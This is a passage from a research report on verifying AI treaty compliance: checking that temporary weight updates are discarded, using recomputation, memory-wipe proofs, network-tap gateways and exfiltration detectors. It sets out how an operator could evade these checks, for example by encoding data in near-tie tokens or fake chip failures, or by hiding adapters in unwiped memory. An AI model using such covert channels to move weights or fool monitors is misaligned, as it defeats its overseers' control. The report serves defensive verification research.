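These results assume that the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari would add hardware that protects the readings and signs them before they leave the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamp a probe around the chip's power cable. The probe belongs to the verifier, the party that checks compliance, and the operator's software can't alter what it measures.

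Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of an H200 chip running 17 language models and various other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip writes the new weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step more than arithmetic does, which would explain why the power draw briefly drops. When they disguised the training, a classifier trained without examples of the disguise being tested still caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four disguises. For the fourth, it caught only 48% to 88% until they added a rule to detect the drop in power. All the recordings came from one chip, so the method may work less well on others.

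### Losing a simple alarm

An optimizer update produces the same power-probe readings whether the operator keeps the new weights or discards them, so the readings couldn't distinguish version A of the hypothetical assistant, which resets, from version B, which doesn't. Even if a sensor could detect a reset, the operator might already have copied the altered weights. These are inferences from how the methods work, since neither study considered a persistence rule or tried to detect a reset.

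Exempting temporary updates would therefore make inspection harder. If a treaty allowed only inference at a data centre, inspectors could treat any optimizer update there as suspicious without knowing its purpose. With an exemption, version A could serve a million queries and make ten million permitted optimizer updates a day, so an alarm that went off for every update would be useless. Inspectors could still compare the total amount of training with what the operator had declared, but this is a much weaker test than checking whether any training took place. One compromise would be to allow temporary updates only at registered sites and keep the simple alarm everywhere else.

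Monitoring the weights themselves would be more informative. Scher and Thiergart list this among possible ways to tell training from inference, because training repeatedly changes the weights stored in memory. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate it would take under three years to develop, but say it is unclear how it would work or how reliable it would be. In principle, such a monitor could detect a reset, because version A's weights would keep returning to the same values while version B's would keep changing.

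The monitor would first have to know which numbers are weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying limits on training, proposes that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and notes that different programs store weights in different places. Hybrid models make this harder because their memory matrices change with every token, even during ordinary inference.

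### Re-running a sample of the answers

Recomputation starts from a log kept by the prover, the party that operates the computers. The prover first commits to the base weights by giving the verifier a hash of them, which is a short fingerprint, commonly 32 bytes long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The prover can therefore keep a 16 GB model secret but can't later substitute another one.

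For each query, the prover logs the input, the random seed, the update rule and the output. The verifier picks some queries at random, loads the committed base weights, repeats the gradient steps and compares its output with the logged one.

Recomputing the second answer can reveal whether the two-weight network kept its first update. The network's base weights are (2, 1), and it takes one gradient step on each query before answering. For the first query, the step leads to (1.98, 0.94), and the answer is 1.98 × 1 + 0.94 × 3 = 4.80. For the second, a verifier who starts again from (2, 1) gets (1.92, 0.96), and the answer is 1.92 × 2 + 0.96 × 1 = 4.80, which matches the first only by coincidence. Version B started the second query from (1.98, 0.94), so it gave a different answer.

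| Query | Verifier's re-run from (2, 1) | Version A's logged answer | Version B's logged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.71 |

All of version A's answers can be reproduced from the base weights, but only the first of version B's can. Version B's operator could make the later answers reproducible by declaring the weights the model actually started from each time, but that would amount to admitting that the updates were lasting.

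Unlike a search for stored weights, recomputation doesn't require finding where the operator kept them. If an old adapter, leftover optimizer state or an undeclared fast-weight memory influenced an answer, the re-run would give a different result. Recomputation therefore tests whether an answer depends only on the declared starting point and the current query, which is close to the FDA's idea of a locked algorithm. Comparing hashes of the base weights before and after a session would be a much weaker test because it would miss anything stored in an adapter.

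A snapshot of the chip's memory, taken just after the second update, could give the verifier a more direct test. In Version A, it would contain (1.92, 0.96), which is one step from the base weights using the logged query. In Version B, it would contain (1.904, 0.902), which that step would not produce. However, a snapshot is itself a saved copy of a temporary update. The prover could keep only a hash of the snapshot, but then the verifier's re-run would have to match exactly, including rounding errors.

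### How rival states might run the check

The log would contain customers' conversations, and the re-run needs the model's weights. Neither side in a treaty would want to hand these to the other. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, sets out a procedure intended for rivals as hostile as two competing superpowers:

1. Devices on the cluster's network links hash all the traffic that enters and leaves. Both parties store the hashes, and the prover keeps the traffic itself.
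2. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random.
3. The prover puts the matching data into an isolated facility inside its own data centre, along with the weights and settings needed to repeat the work.
4. Computers trusted by different parties separately check the data against the hashes and re-run the computation.
5. If these computers agree, the facility releases a verdict and nothing else.

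The verifier needs powerful chips to re-run a large model, but it might not trust them. Cankaya would give such a chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer. A simpler, more trustworthy device would then compare the chip's output with that answer. A compromised chip couldn't fake a match because it wouldn't have access to the claimed answer.

Different failures of the procedure call for different responses. If the prover can't produce the data, or the data don't match the hash, the prover fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the prover may have cheated or recorded the wrong settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the checking computers disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the facility and the parties investigate.

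Large training runs are harder to monitor this way than inference, because the machines exchange so much data. Temporary updates might be closer to inference, because the gradient steps for one query can run on a small group of chips, where only the query goes in and only the answer comes out. Cankaya doesn't discuss this case, and some parts of the proposed system don't exist yet.

### How many answers the verifier has to check

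Suppose a fraction p of the logged answers are false, meaning that they don't follow from the declared base weights. If the verifier checks k answers at random, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one answer in 1,000 is false, p is 0.1%. Checking 3,200 answers then gives a 96% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.999^3,200 = 0.96

| Answers checked | 1% are false | 0.1% are false | 0.01% are false |
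|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The same 3,200 checks work whether a service handles a million queries a day or a billion, which is why Cankaya considers random sampling practical for very large data centres. Random checks would easily catch Version B, because all but the first of its 1,000 answers are false.

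The verifier is less likely to catch a violation concentrated in a few long sessions. A single false session among a million has a 0.3% chance of being in a sample of 3,200. The verifier can instead sample sessions in proportion to the computation they used, so that a session that used 10% of the computation would come up in about one check in ten.

The MIRI draft sets a monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips can perform this computation in less than two minutes, or about 0.12% of a day. If the operator hid that much training behind false log entries, 3,200 checks sampled this way from the day's work would catch it about 98% of the time.

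Even a modest chance of detection can deter cheating that has to continue. Cankaya assumes that a state would want to keep its violations secret, so one detection could spoil the plan. If each day's checks had a 10% chance of detecting the cheating, the chance of detection within 30 days would be 96%.

The formula is correct only if a check always exposes a false answer. If a check does so only half the time, the verifier needs about 6,400 checks to get the same 96%.

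### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Small differences in the numbers a language model computes may not change the words it outputs. Similarly, if the two-weight network rounded its answers to whole numbers, versions A and B would both answer 5 to the second query, and the check would miss the difference.

Rounding can also make honest re-runs give different results, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on how many other customers' queries it is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one large model gave 80 different outputs when run 1,000 times on the same input, although it always picked the word with the highest score.

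One method measures how far apart two runs are and doesn't require them to be identical. To choose each token, a model gives every candidate a score, adds random noise and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it. Suppose the verifier's totals are 3.80 for "cat", 3.75 for "dog" and 1.90 for "sofa". If the logged token is "dog", the gap is only 0.05, which could easily come from rounding, but rounding is unlikely to explain the gap of 1.90 for "sofa". The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs.

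When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably tell within 300 tokens when a provider had secretly stored the weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. Subtler changes, such as storing the cache less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method was less sensitive when the honest runs came from a mixture of chip types, and for one model its standard score could no longer detect the smallest changes.

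All these tests used models with fixed weights, so it is unclear how well the method would detect a carried-over update. One small update might change very few words. But version B moves further from the base weights with each query, so the evidence should get stronger. The main exception would be training that affects answers on only one subject, because the verifier would have to sample queries on that subject to notice it.

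Test-time training also lets rounding errors build up further, because the verifier has to repeat the gradient steps before it can recompute the answer. The verifier could accept larger differences between its results and the operator's, but this would make it easier for a dishonest operator to cheat.

The alternative is to replay the computation exactly. Cankaya argues that this is possible for inference if the prover records the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size, which is the number of queries processed together. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights. The OPEN-1B project showed that training can also be replayed exactly, but this can slow the training considerably.

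Some mismatches will occur even if nobody cheats. If a technical fault spoiled one honest check in 1,000, a verifier who made 3,200 checks would find about three mismatches. Cankaya points out that the agreement will collapse if states treat every fault as a violation, but the checks will deter nobody if states accept every excuse. The parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

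### What re-running costs

Re-running ordinary inference takes less chip time than running it the first time. A model must generate its answer one token at a time, but a verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this often lets a chip handle three to five times as many tokens per second.

Gradient steps don't allow the same shortcut, because each one starts from the weights that the last one produced. Suppose the assistant has 8 billion weights and takes ten steps on a query of 1,000 tokens, then writes an answer of 1,000 tokens. By the usual rules of thumb, checking the answer takes:

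| | Without weight updates | With ten gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the training | None | 4.8 × 10^14 FLOP |
| Checking the answer | 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP |
| Total | 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^14 FLOP |

The check with training takes 16 times as much computation, but 3,200 such checks would still take less than half an hour on one H100 at top speed. The amount of computation is therefore not a serious objection to checking short sessions.

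Long sessions are harder to check. Repeating 3,200 TTT-Discover runs, at about $500 each, would cost around $1.6 million. An agent that updated its weights for three weeks could take tens of thousands of steps, and a verifier starting from the base weights would have to repeat them all to check its last answer.

Inspectors of conventional training could avoid this by repeating only short segments between the checkpoints in an operator's registry. Scher and Thiergart rate this approach as moderately feasible and estimate one to five years of development. For a temporary update, however, each checkpoint is a copy of weights the operator is supposed to discard. A treaty could let operators keep checkpoints for a few weeks and require them to delete everything once the verifier had chosen its sample. That would make the checks practical, but the updates would exist for longer, and someone would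 have to confirm the deletion.

### A match doesn't rule out a copy

If the operator of version A saves the delta from the second query, (−0.08, −0.04), before resetting, the logged answer and the verifier's re-run are both still 4.80. The operator could save the delta from every query and pass every check. Recomputation can show that no earlier update influenced the sampled answers, but not that those updates were discarded.

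This is still useful. If the checks cover all of an operator's work, the operator can't use a saved delta in the service without risking detection. Most ways of accumulating training require starting a later session from merged weights, which recomputation could also expose. But the operator could take the deltas to a computer the verifier doesn't know about, or wait until the treaty ends to use them.

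The log contains the instructions for recomputing the update, although with ordinary gradient descent this takes as much computation as the original training. With MeZO or an evolution strategy, the operator should leave the measured slopes or scores out of the log, because including them would let someone recover the update with almost no computation. The verifier can recompute the slopes or scores from the input.

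Recomputation also checks only the work that an operator declares. An operator could log version A's sessions honestly and use its other chips for undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart's answer is compute accounting, in which the operator shows that its verified work leaves too little computing time for a violation. But the totals are rarely exact. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10^25 FLOP that actually uses 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. An operator might be able to hide other work in a gap like that.

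A prover might fake a record of work it never did. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that some false training records could pass a simple re-run, especially if the verifier accepts approximate matches, and that catching them would require further tests.

### Certificates signed by the chip

With hardware attestation, the chip itself would produce the record. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate for each result, confirming that a particular model produced it from particular inputs. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, could ensure that the chip issues a certificate for everything it does, so that the operator couldn't omit a session it wanted to hide. A limited version of such certificates already exists.

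For version A, a certificate might show that the chip loaded weights with the declared hash, took ten gradient steps, answered the query and then held weights with that hash again. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar use of hashes to prove that a company deploys the same model that evaluators tested. They consider the technology close to ready, though perhaps not secure enough on existing chips.

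Unlike recomputation, a certificate could also provide evidence that no copy of the altered weights had left the chip, if it confirmed exactly which program had run and inspectors knew that the program never sent those weights anywhere. This would work only if nobody could read the chip's memory by other means. None of these papers proposes certificates for this purpose, but the idea follows from their accounts of what attestation can do.

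That condition is hard to meet when the suspect is a government that owns the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) says that even advanced chips such as the H100 have no trustworthy record of their use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the counters. Researchers have repeatedly broken the secure enclaves in Intel and AMD processors, which are supposed to protect programs from the computer's owner. Nvidia offers a similar protected mode but says it isn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks.

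Baker and colleagues add that a state may not trust the companies that designed and made the chips, and that engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware after manufacture. If a serious flaw meant replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, it would cost $120 billion. They think better security might still be possible in the longer term.

Cankaya is more pessimistic and advises researchers to give up on building AI chips that two rival states would both trust. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for inspecting nuclear weapons, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya would assume that the prover's chips are untrustworthy and place monitors around them, on the network links that a copied update would have to cross and in the memory where it would have to be stored.

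## Can a data centre prove that it has erased an update?

An operator that passes every recomputation check may still have a copy of a discarded update in the data centre's memory, or may have sent one out of the building. A memory wipe, which overwrites all of a machine's storage, destroys the copies in memory. But it is hard to prove that the wipe happened, because the operator's software can report that a disk is empty even when it isn't. A wipe also can't remove copies that have already left the building, so inspectors have to monitor the network cables as well.

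### Filling the memory so that nothing else fits

A verifier can't see that a file is missing, but it can check that a memory is full of something else. A proof of secure erasure works this way. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, developed several such protocols for cheap internet-connected devices that may carry malware. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how the company, a hardware firm, adapted one of them for AI servers:

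1. **Seed.** The verifier sends the prover a short random seed.
2. **Fill.** The prover uses the seed to compute a huge number of 32-byte values and writes them over its whole memory. Each value is a hash of its own position and of several earlier values.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier names a random location, and the prover has to return the value stored there within a time limit. They repeat this many times.
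4. **Check.** The verifier computes the right values from the same seed and compares them with the prover's answers.

Suppose the memory has ten slots and the prover secretly keeps an old adapter in one of them. It can then store only nine of the ten values, so it has a 90% chance of passing each challenge. The chance of passing 50 in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. In general, a prover that stores the required values in a share s of its memory passes r challenges with probability s^r. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 KB of memory and malware that needs 6 KB. The chance that the malware goes undetected through 112 challenges is about 0.94^112, or one in a thousand.

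This works only if the prover can't recompute a missing value before the time runs out. A simple chain, in which each value is a hash of the one before, would fail because a cheater could delete every second value, free half the memory, and rebuild any missing value with a single hash. Bursuc and colleagues therefore arrange the dependencies in a more complex graph. If the prover is supposed to store 100 values and a cheater keeps only 90, at least ten of the values take a long series of hashes to rebuild, whichever 90 the cheater chose.

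The verifier could instead send the prover enough random data to fill the memory. That is simpler, but Amodo Design estimates that sending the 500 TB needed for a whole rack over a standard 400 Gb/s link would take two to three hours. Using a seed avoids almost all of this data transfer.

### Everything at once, and no outside help

The prover has to fill all its storage at the same time. If it wiped one disk on Monday and another on Tuesday, it could move the adapter to the second disk before the first wipe and back again before the second, so the adapter would survive two genuine wipes. The same trick works between servers, and between a chip's fast memory and an ordinary disk. The verifier should therefore challenge every device in a single session, in an order that the prover can't predict.

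Outside help defeats the proof more directly. A machine elsewhere could compute the values and send the right answer for each challenge while the prover's own memory still held the adapter. Most earlier software-based protocols assumed that the device was isolated, which in practice could mean jamming its signals or putting it in a metal cage. Bursuc and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. The prover may communicate freely with an accomplice between challenges, as long as the accomplice is too far away to help during one.

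Data centres make this condition harder to meet because their networks can pass a message between machines in microseconds. Amodo's calculations use a round trip of 1 millisecond, which the firm regards as a safe overestimate. In that time, light can travel about 100 km along an optical fibre and back, so a limit of 1 millisecond wouldn't exclude a helper in the next building, although it would stop the prover from recomputing a value. The verifier would need to set a much shorter limit or, more simply, have inspectors unplug the outside connections during the wipe.

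The proof also doesn't cover memory that the verifier doesn't know exists. A server with 10 TB of declared storage can pass even if another terabyte is hidden behind a panel, so an inspector has to establish how much storage the building contains before the proof is useful. Amodo also lists network switches among the devices whose memory nobody has yet worked out how to wipe.

### Amodo Design's experiments

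Amodo first tried the protocol on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. It erased more than 1,900 MB of the computer's 2 GB of memory and all of an attached disk. Much of the work was getting access to the memory. An operating system normally controls where a program's data is stored, and it may move some of the data to disk or shut down a program that requests too much memory, so Amodo built the eraser into the core of a stripped-down operating system. When the eraser overwrote the wrong part of the memory, the computer crashed.

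The firm then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could produce the values. The processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 per millisecond, so rebuilding a missing value had to take more hashes than that, and Amodo chose 65,536. Meeting this requirement takes a lot of computation, because the prover must compute and then discard many intermediate values in the graph. With one large graph for 130 GiB of memory, the prover would have to compute about 2,000 values for each one it stored, and the wipe would take 61 hours.

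Amodo reduced the time by dividing the memory into many small graphs, which need fewer intermediate values, and computing them in parallel. It also used different hash functions for the processor's memory and the AI chips' memory, so that an operator couldn't easily use one to cheat on the other's wipe. Amodo hasn't wiped a compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, but scaling up its results gives an estimate of about 43 minutes. Amodo had also corrected its first published results, which left out part of the security requirement.

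The 43 minutes don't include disks. Amodo tested a 1 TB drive with an advertised writing speed of 4,000 MB/s. The drive slowed after about 12 GiB, and writing the whole terabyte took about an hour and 35 minutes, an average of only 160 MiB/s. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of disk storage would need about 24 hours. Writing to several disks in parallel may help, and Amodo is also considering data centres that keep the disks away from the compute trays.

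A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3% of an operator's computing time, if all the trays could run it at once. Wiping the disks too would take up about 14%, even if done only weekly. This is a strong argument for servers without disks, which would load the base weights from a separate store after each wipe. The verifier could check the hash of the weights as they arrived, but it would also have to make sure that the servers couldn't write to the store.

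### How much memory may stay unwiped?

Some memory always goes unwiped, because the program that does the wiping has to occupy some of it. Amodo aims to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped. That is a tiny part of a modern AI server's memory, but it could hold twelve of the 84 MB adapters that an operator might train for a model with 8 billion weights. If every tray in a rack left that much unwiped, the total would be several times higher.

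*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* bases its requirement for a wipe on the size of the data to be erased. A rack with 100 chips, each with 192 GB of memory, has 19.2 TB of memory. A 1 GB model takes up about 0.005% of this, so the wipe has to cover more than 99.99% of the memory to leave no room for it. Smaller files need a more complete wipe and more challenges, since the verifier is less likely to check the memory where the prover hid them. The table extends the estimate to two kinds of saved update, using the s^r formula and assuming 1,000 challenges per second.

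| What the prover hides | Share of memory to wipe | Challenges for a 95% chance of detection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB model | 99.995% | 58,000 | 1 minute |
| 84 MB adapter | 99.9996% | 680,000 | 11 minutes |
| 40 KB record of a MeZO run | 99.9999998% | 1.4 billion | 17 days |

The verifier could shorten these times by challenging many trays at once. But it also has to compute the correct answer to each challenge, which Amodo describes as the slow part of this phase.

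These figures assume a cheater who computes genuine values and never guesses. Bursuc and colleagues prove their tightest bound for this kind of cheater and a looser one for cheaters without that restriction. For graphs the size of Amodo's, the looser bound wouldn't rule out a cheater who kept about 12% of the memory. Such an attack may well be impossible, but a treaty that demanded a 99.99% wipe would require more than the general proof guarantees.

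A wipe can therefore give good evidence that no full copy of a large model remains in a known set of machines. The evidence is much weaker for an adapter, and close to worthless for a list of seeds and scores. Even after a perfect wipe, a state with a good laboratory might recover traces of the old data from memory. Bursuc and colleagues treat preventing this, known as forensic erasure, as a separate problem.

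### Watching the cables

If an operator sent the delta to another site before the wipe, nothing in the building will reveal it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway through which all of a data centre's traffic would have to pass.

The gateway first removes places where the operator could hide a message. A sender can often choose the values of some fields in a network packet, such as port numbers, and could use them to encode information. The gateway replaces these values with random numbers that the prover and verifier generate together, so neither can control them. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise encode a message in the gaps between packets.

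It then computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. An optical splitter, a passive glass device that divides a beam of light, gives the prover a copy of that signal, so the prover can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. The verifier can later pick hashes for recomputation. If the operator had sent out a delta as an ordinary file, no declared query and answer would match its hash.

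Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information could still get through. For example, an operator could pretend that a chip had failed partway through an answer and use the stopping point as a signal. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, each fake failure carries about 13 bits. A cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 real failures a day, so roughly 1,000 bits a day could leave without an unusual failure rate. That is far too slow for sending a model, but the 26-byte adapter that improved a model's mathematics needs only 208 bits. Sixteen fake failures would carry it, in about four hours at the normal failure rate.

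The proposal doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, since users may write anything in a prompt. An accomplice could therefore send a saved delta back into the data centre after a wipe. Recomputation would have a good chance of exposing the mismatch if the operator then used the delta to answer customers, but if it were used only for internal work, the verifier would have to notice the missing computing time.

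Bandwidth limits are cruder but easier to install. According to the forum post, governments could securely cap each rack at 100 KB/s with a year's preparation, whereas memory wipes may be impractical. The two measures work better together, because a rack capped at 100 KB/s can send out at most 8.6 GB between daily wipes, so a wipe would erase a 140 GB copy of a model long before the rack could send all of it. But the rack could still send about 100 adapters of 84 MB each in that time.

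### Data hidden in the model's answers

The operator can also hide an update in text that looks like normal output. If a model gives "big" and "large" almost equal probability as the next word, the operator could program the server to write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. A colluding customer could then reassemble the update from thousands of ordinary-looking answers. The gateway would hash these answers like any others.

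Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* how far recomputation can close this channel. A verifier with the random seed can predict almost every token. Only about 2% of tokens were close enough to a tie for rounding errors to change the choice, and a careful cheater has to hide the message in those. On a model with 30 billion weights, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. At the paper's assumed traffic level, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

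The same limit is much less reassuring at a larger data centre. Cankaya and colleagues convert it to about 0.1 bits per token. Their cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 million bits per second at full capacity, which is enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days. The next table applies the same rate to different forms of a saved update.

| Saved update | Tokens needed | One chip | 200,000 chips |
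|---|---|---|---|
| 26-byte adapter | 2,080 | 1 second | Almost instantly |
| 40 KB MeZO record | 3.2 million | 27 minutes | Almost instantly |
| 84 MB adapter | 6.7 billion | 39 days | 17 seconds |
| 140 GB full copy | 11 trillion | 180 years | 8 hours |

These worst cases assume that the operator controls every answer and uses all of the remaining freedom. Doing so would produce an unusual number of near-tie mismatches, which a patient verifier might notice.

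Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built a test for such patterns. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues first tried a simple version of the earlier method, which raises an alarm at the first token in its most suspicious category. This version raised an alarm on nearly every stream of honest answers and missed every attack by a server that didn't know the random seed.

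The paper's own test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose honest servers give a suspicious answer at most 10% of the time. In a simplified version of the test, each suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and each normal answer halves it. For an honest server, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If four of the first five answers were suspicious, the score would reach about 460, above the alarm level of 200. The verifier can check the score after every answer indefinitely, and the total chance of a false alarm stays below 1%, as long as the honest traffic used for calibration resembles later traffic.

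The test caught every simulated attack by servers that didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Results were mixed against servers that knew it and hid data only in near-ties:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

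Under a treaty, the suspect would run the servers and normally know the seed, so the harder case is probably the relevant one. The undetected attack on the last model could have sent about 265 bytes in 250 answers, enough for ten of the 26-byte adapters. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that limiting leaks to such low rates could slow the theft of a whole model but wouldn't protect small secrets.

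Exact replay would close most of this gap, because the operator could no longer hide data in near-ties. Cankaya and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek that makes inference on a leading model deterministic with little overhead. But all the detection experiments used models with fixed weights, and the extra rounding errors from test-time training could let the operator hide more data.

These methods also cannot flag an update that the declared program is supposed to send out. A commercial training service, for instance, may return the finished adapter to its customer. The traffic would match the log, so the treaty itself would have to forbid exempt sessions from outputting weights, deltas or lists of scores.

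### The log survives the wipe

The log that makes recomputation possible also lets the operator rebuild discarded updates, even after wiping every server perfectly. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the operator keeps all the traffic in readable form for a year.

A treaty could count rebuilding the erased update as new training if it happened in a monitored data centre, but nobody would count it if the operator copied the log of conversations to a secret data centre and rebuilt the update there. The conversations may also survive a wipe of the monitored data centre, because a chat company can store its customers' messages on its own web servers elsewhere before they reach the AI chips.

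The wipe also has to spare the log, which is very large. For 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate up to 1,260 petabytes a year, at a cost of about €22.5 million in hard drives. Most of the data is standard text, because they assume that about 200 bytes of it surround each token. The operator could compress the log, store deltas in the freed space, and still reproduce any part of the log on demand. A verifier could therefore confirm that the log was complete without showing that the disks contained nothing else. One solution might be to keep the log on separate machines that accept data only through the gateway, so that every byte written there has a hash.

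Keeping the log for less time would reduce the problem. The verifier could choose its sample each month, complete its checks, and then have the operator wipe the log along with everything else. But a short retention period makes it harder to investigate later suspicions, and customers often expect to find their old conversations. A treaty probably can't require operators to destroy all the inputs, so updates could still be recomputed, and the treaty would have to focus on where the computing happens.

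### Recomputation, wipes and taps together

Cankaya's working draft for MIRI combines network taps, sampled recomputation, memory wipes and physical monitoring in one system. It isn't designed for a persistence rule, but it could be adapted to one. For a service like version A of the hypothetical assistant, which resets after every query, a week might go like this:

1. The operator commits to the base weights, the update rule and the computing limit for each session.
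2. The gateway hashes all traffic, and a limiter caps how fast each rack can send data.
3. The verifier picks sessions at random, and an isolated facility recomputes them from the base weights.
4. At the end of the week, inspectors disconnect the outside links. The operator fills all the servers' memory at once and answers the verifier's challenges.
5. The servers reload the base weights, whose hash the verifier checks, and the links come back on.

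An operator that wanted to keep an update would then have few good ways to do so. The wipe would destroy any full copy left on a server. If the operator sent the copy out openly, it would have to explain the hash. If it started a later session from altered weights, the recomputed answers would differ. It could still hide a small record in a few thousand answers or in the unwiped memory, or save the inputs and repeat the work at a secret site.

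| Part | What it leaves unchecked | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Copies that never affect an answer; undeclared work | Tests on models with fixed weights |
| Memory wipes | The unwiped remainder; undeclared devices; anything already sent | A Raspberry Pi test; speed measurements on H200 hardware |
| Network taps | Data hidden in prompts and answers; routes other than the cables | A detailed design; a slow software simulation |
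| Bandwidth limits | Anything small | Simple devices that should be feasible within a year |
| Hidden-data detection | Leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token | Tests on open models with up to 32 billion weights |

All of this depends on guarding the building, since an employee could otherwise carry data out on a memory stick. Cankaya's draft proposes monitoring everyone who enters and what they touch, and using sensors to detect radio or sound signals from the servers. The draft's target is a total cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

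According to the forum post, slowing training in general would require at least one of its three stronger measures to work: accounting for over 95% of a data centre's computation, wiping memory every few minutes, or cutting hidden data below 0.01% of traffic. Published results fall well short of the last two. Amodo estimates that a wipe without disks would take 43 minutes, and the 0.5% limit on hidden data is 50 times too high. The post reported no prototype that met any of the three standards, although its author later came to think they were feasible at short notice.

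A persistence rule could probably work with less frequent wipes. If recomputation already keeps old updates out of later answers, the wipes only have to limit how long a hidden copy can survive, and weekly wipes may be enough. More frequent wipes wouldn't help much with the smallest records, since those can leave within seconds.

Most of the equipment still has to be built. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration gateway in a few months, mostly from parts already on sale. *Fides*, an open-source project, offers a software testbed for taps that hash network packets. It reports that Amodo graded the engineering work needed for a similar plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Amodo listed four pieces of work as active, six as not started and seven as not on track, and rated the prospects for memory wipes as uncertain.
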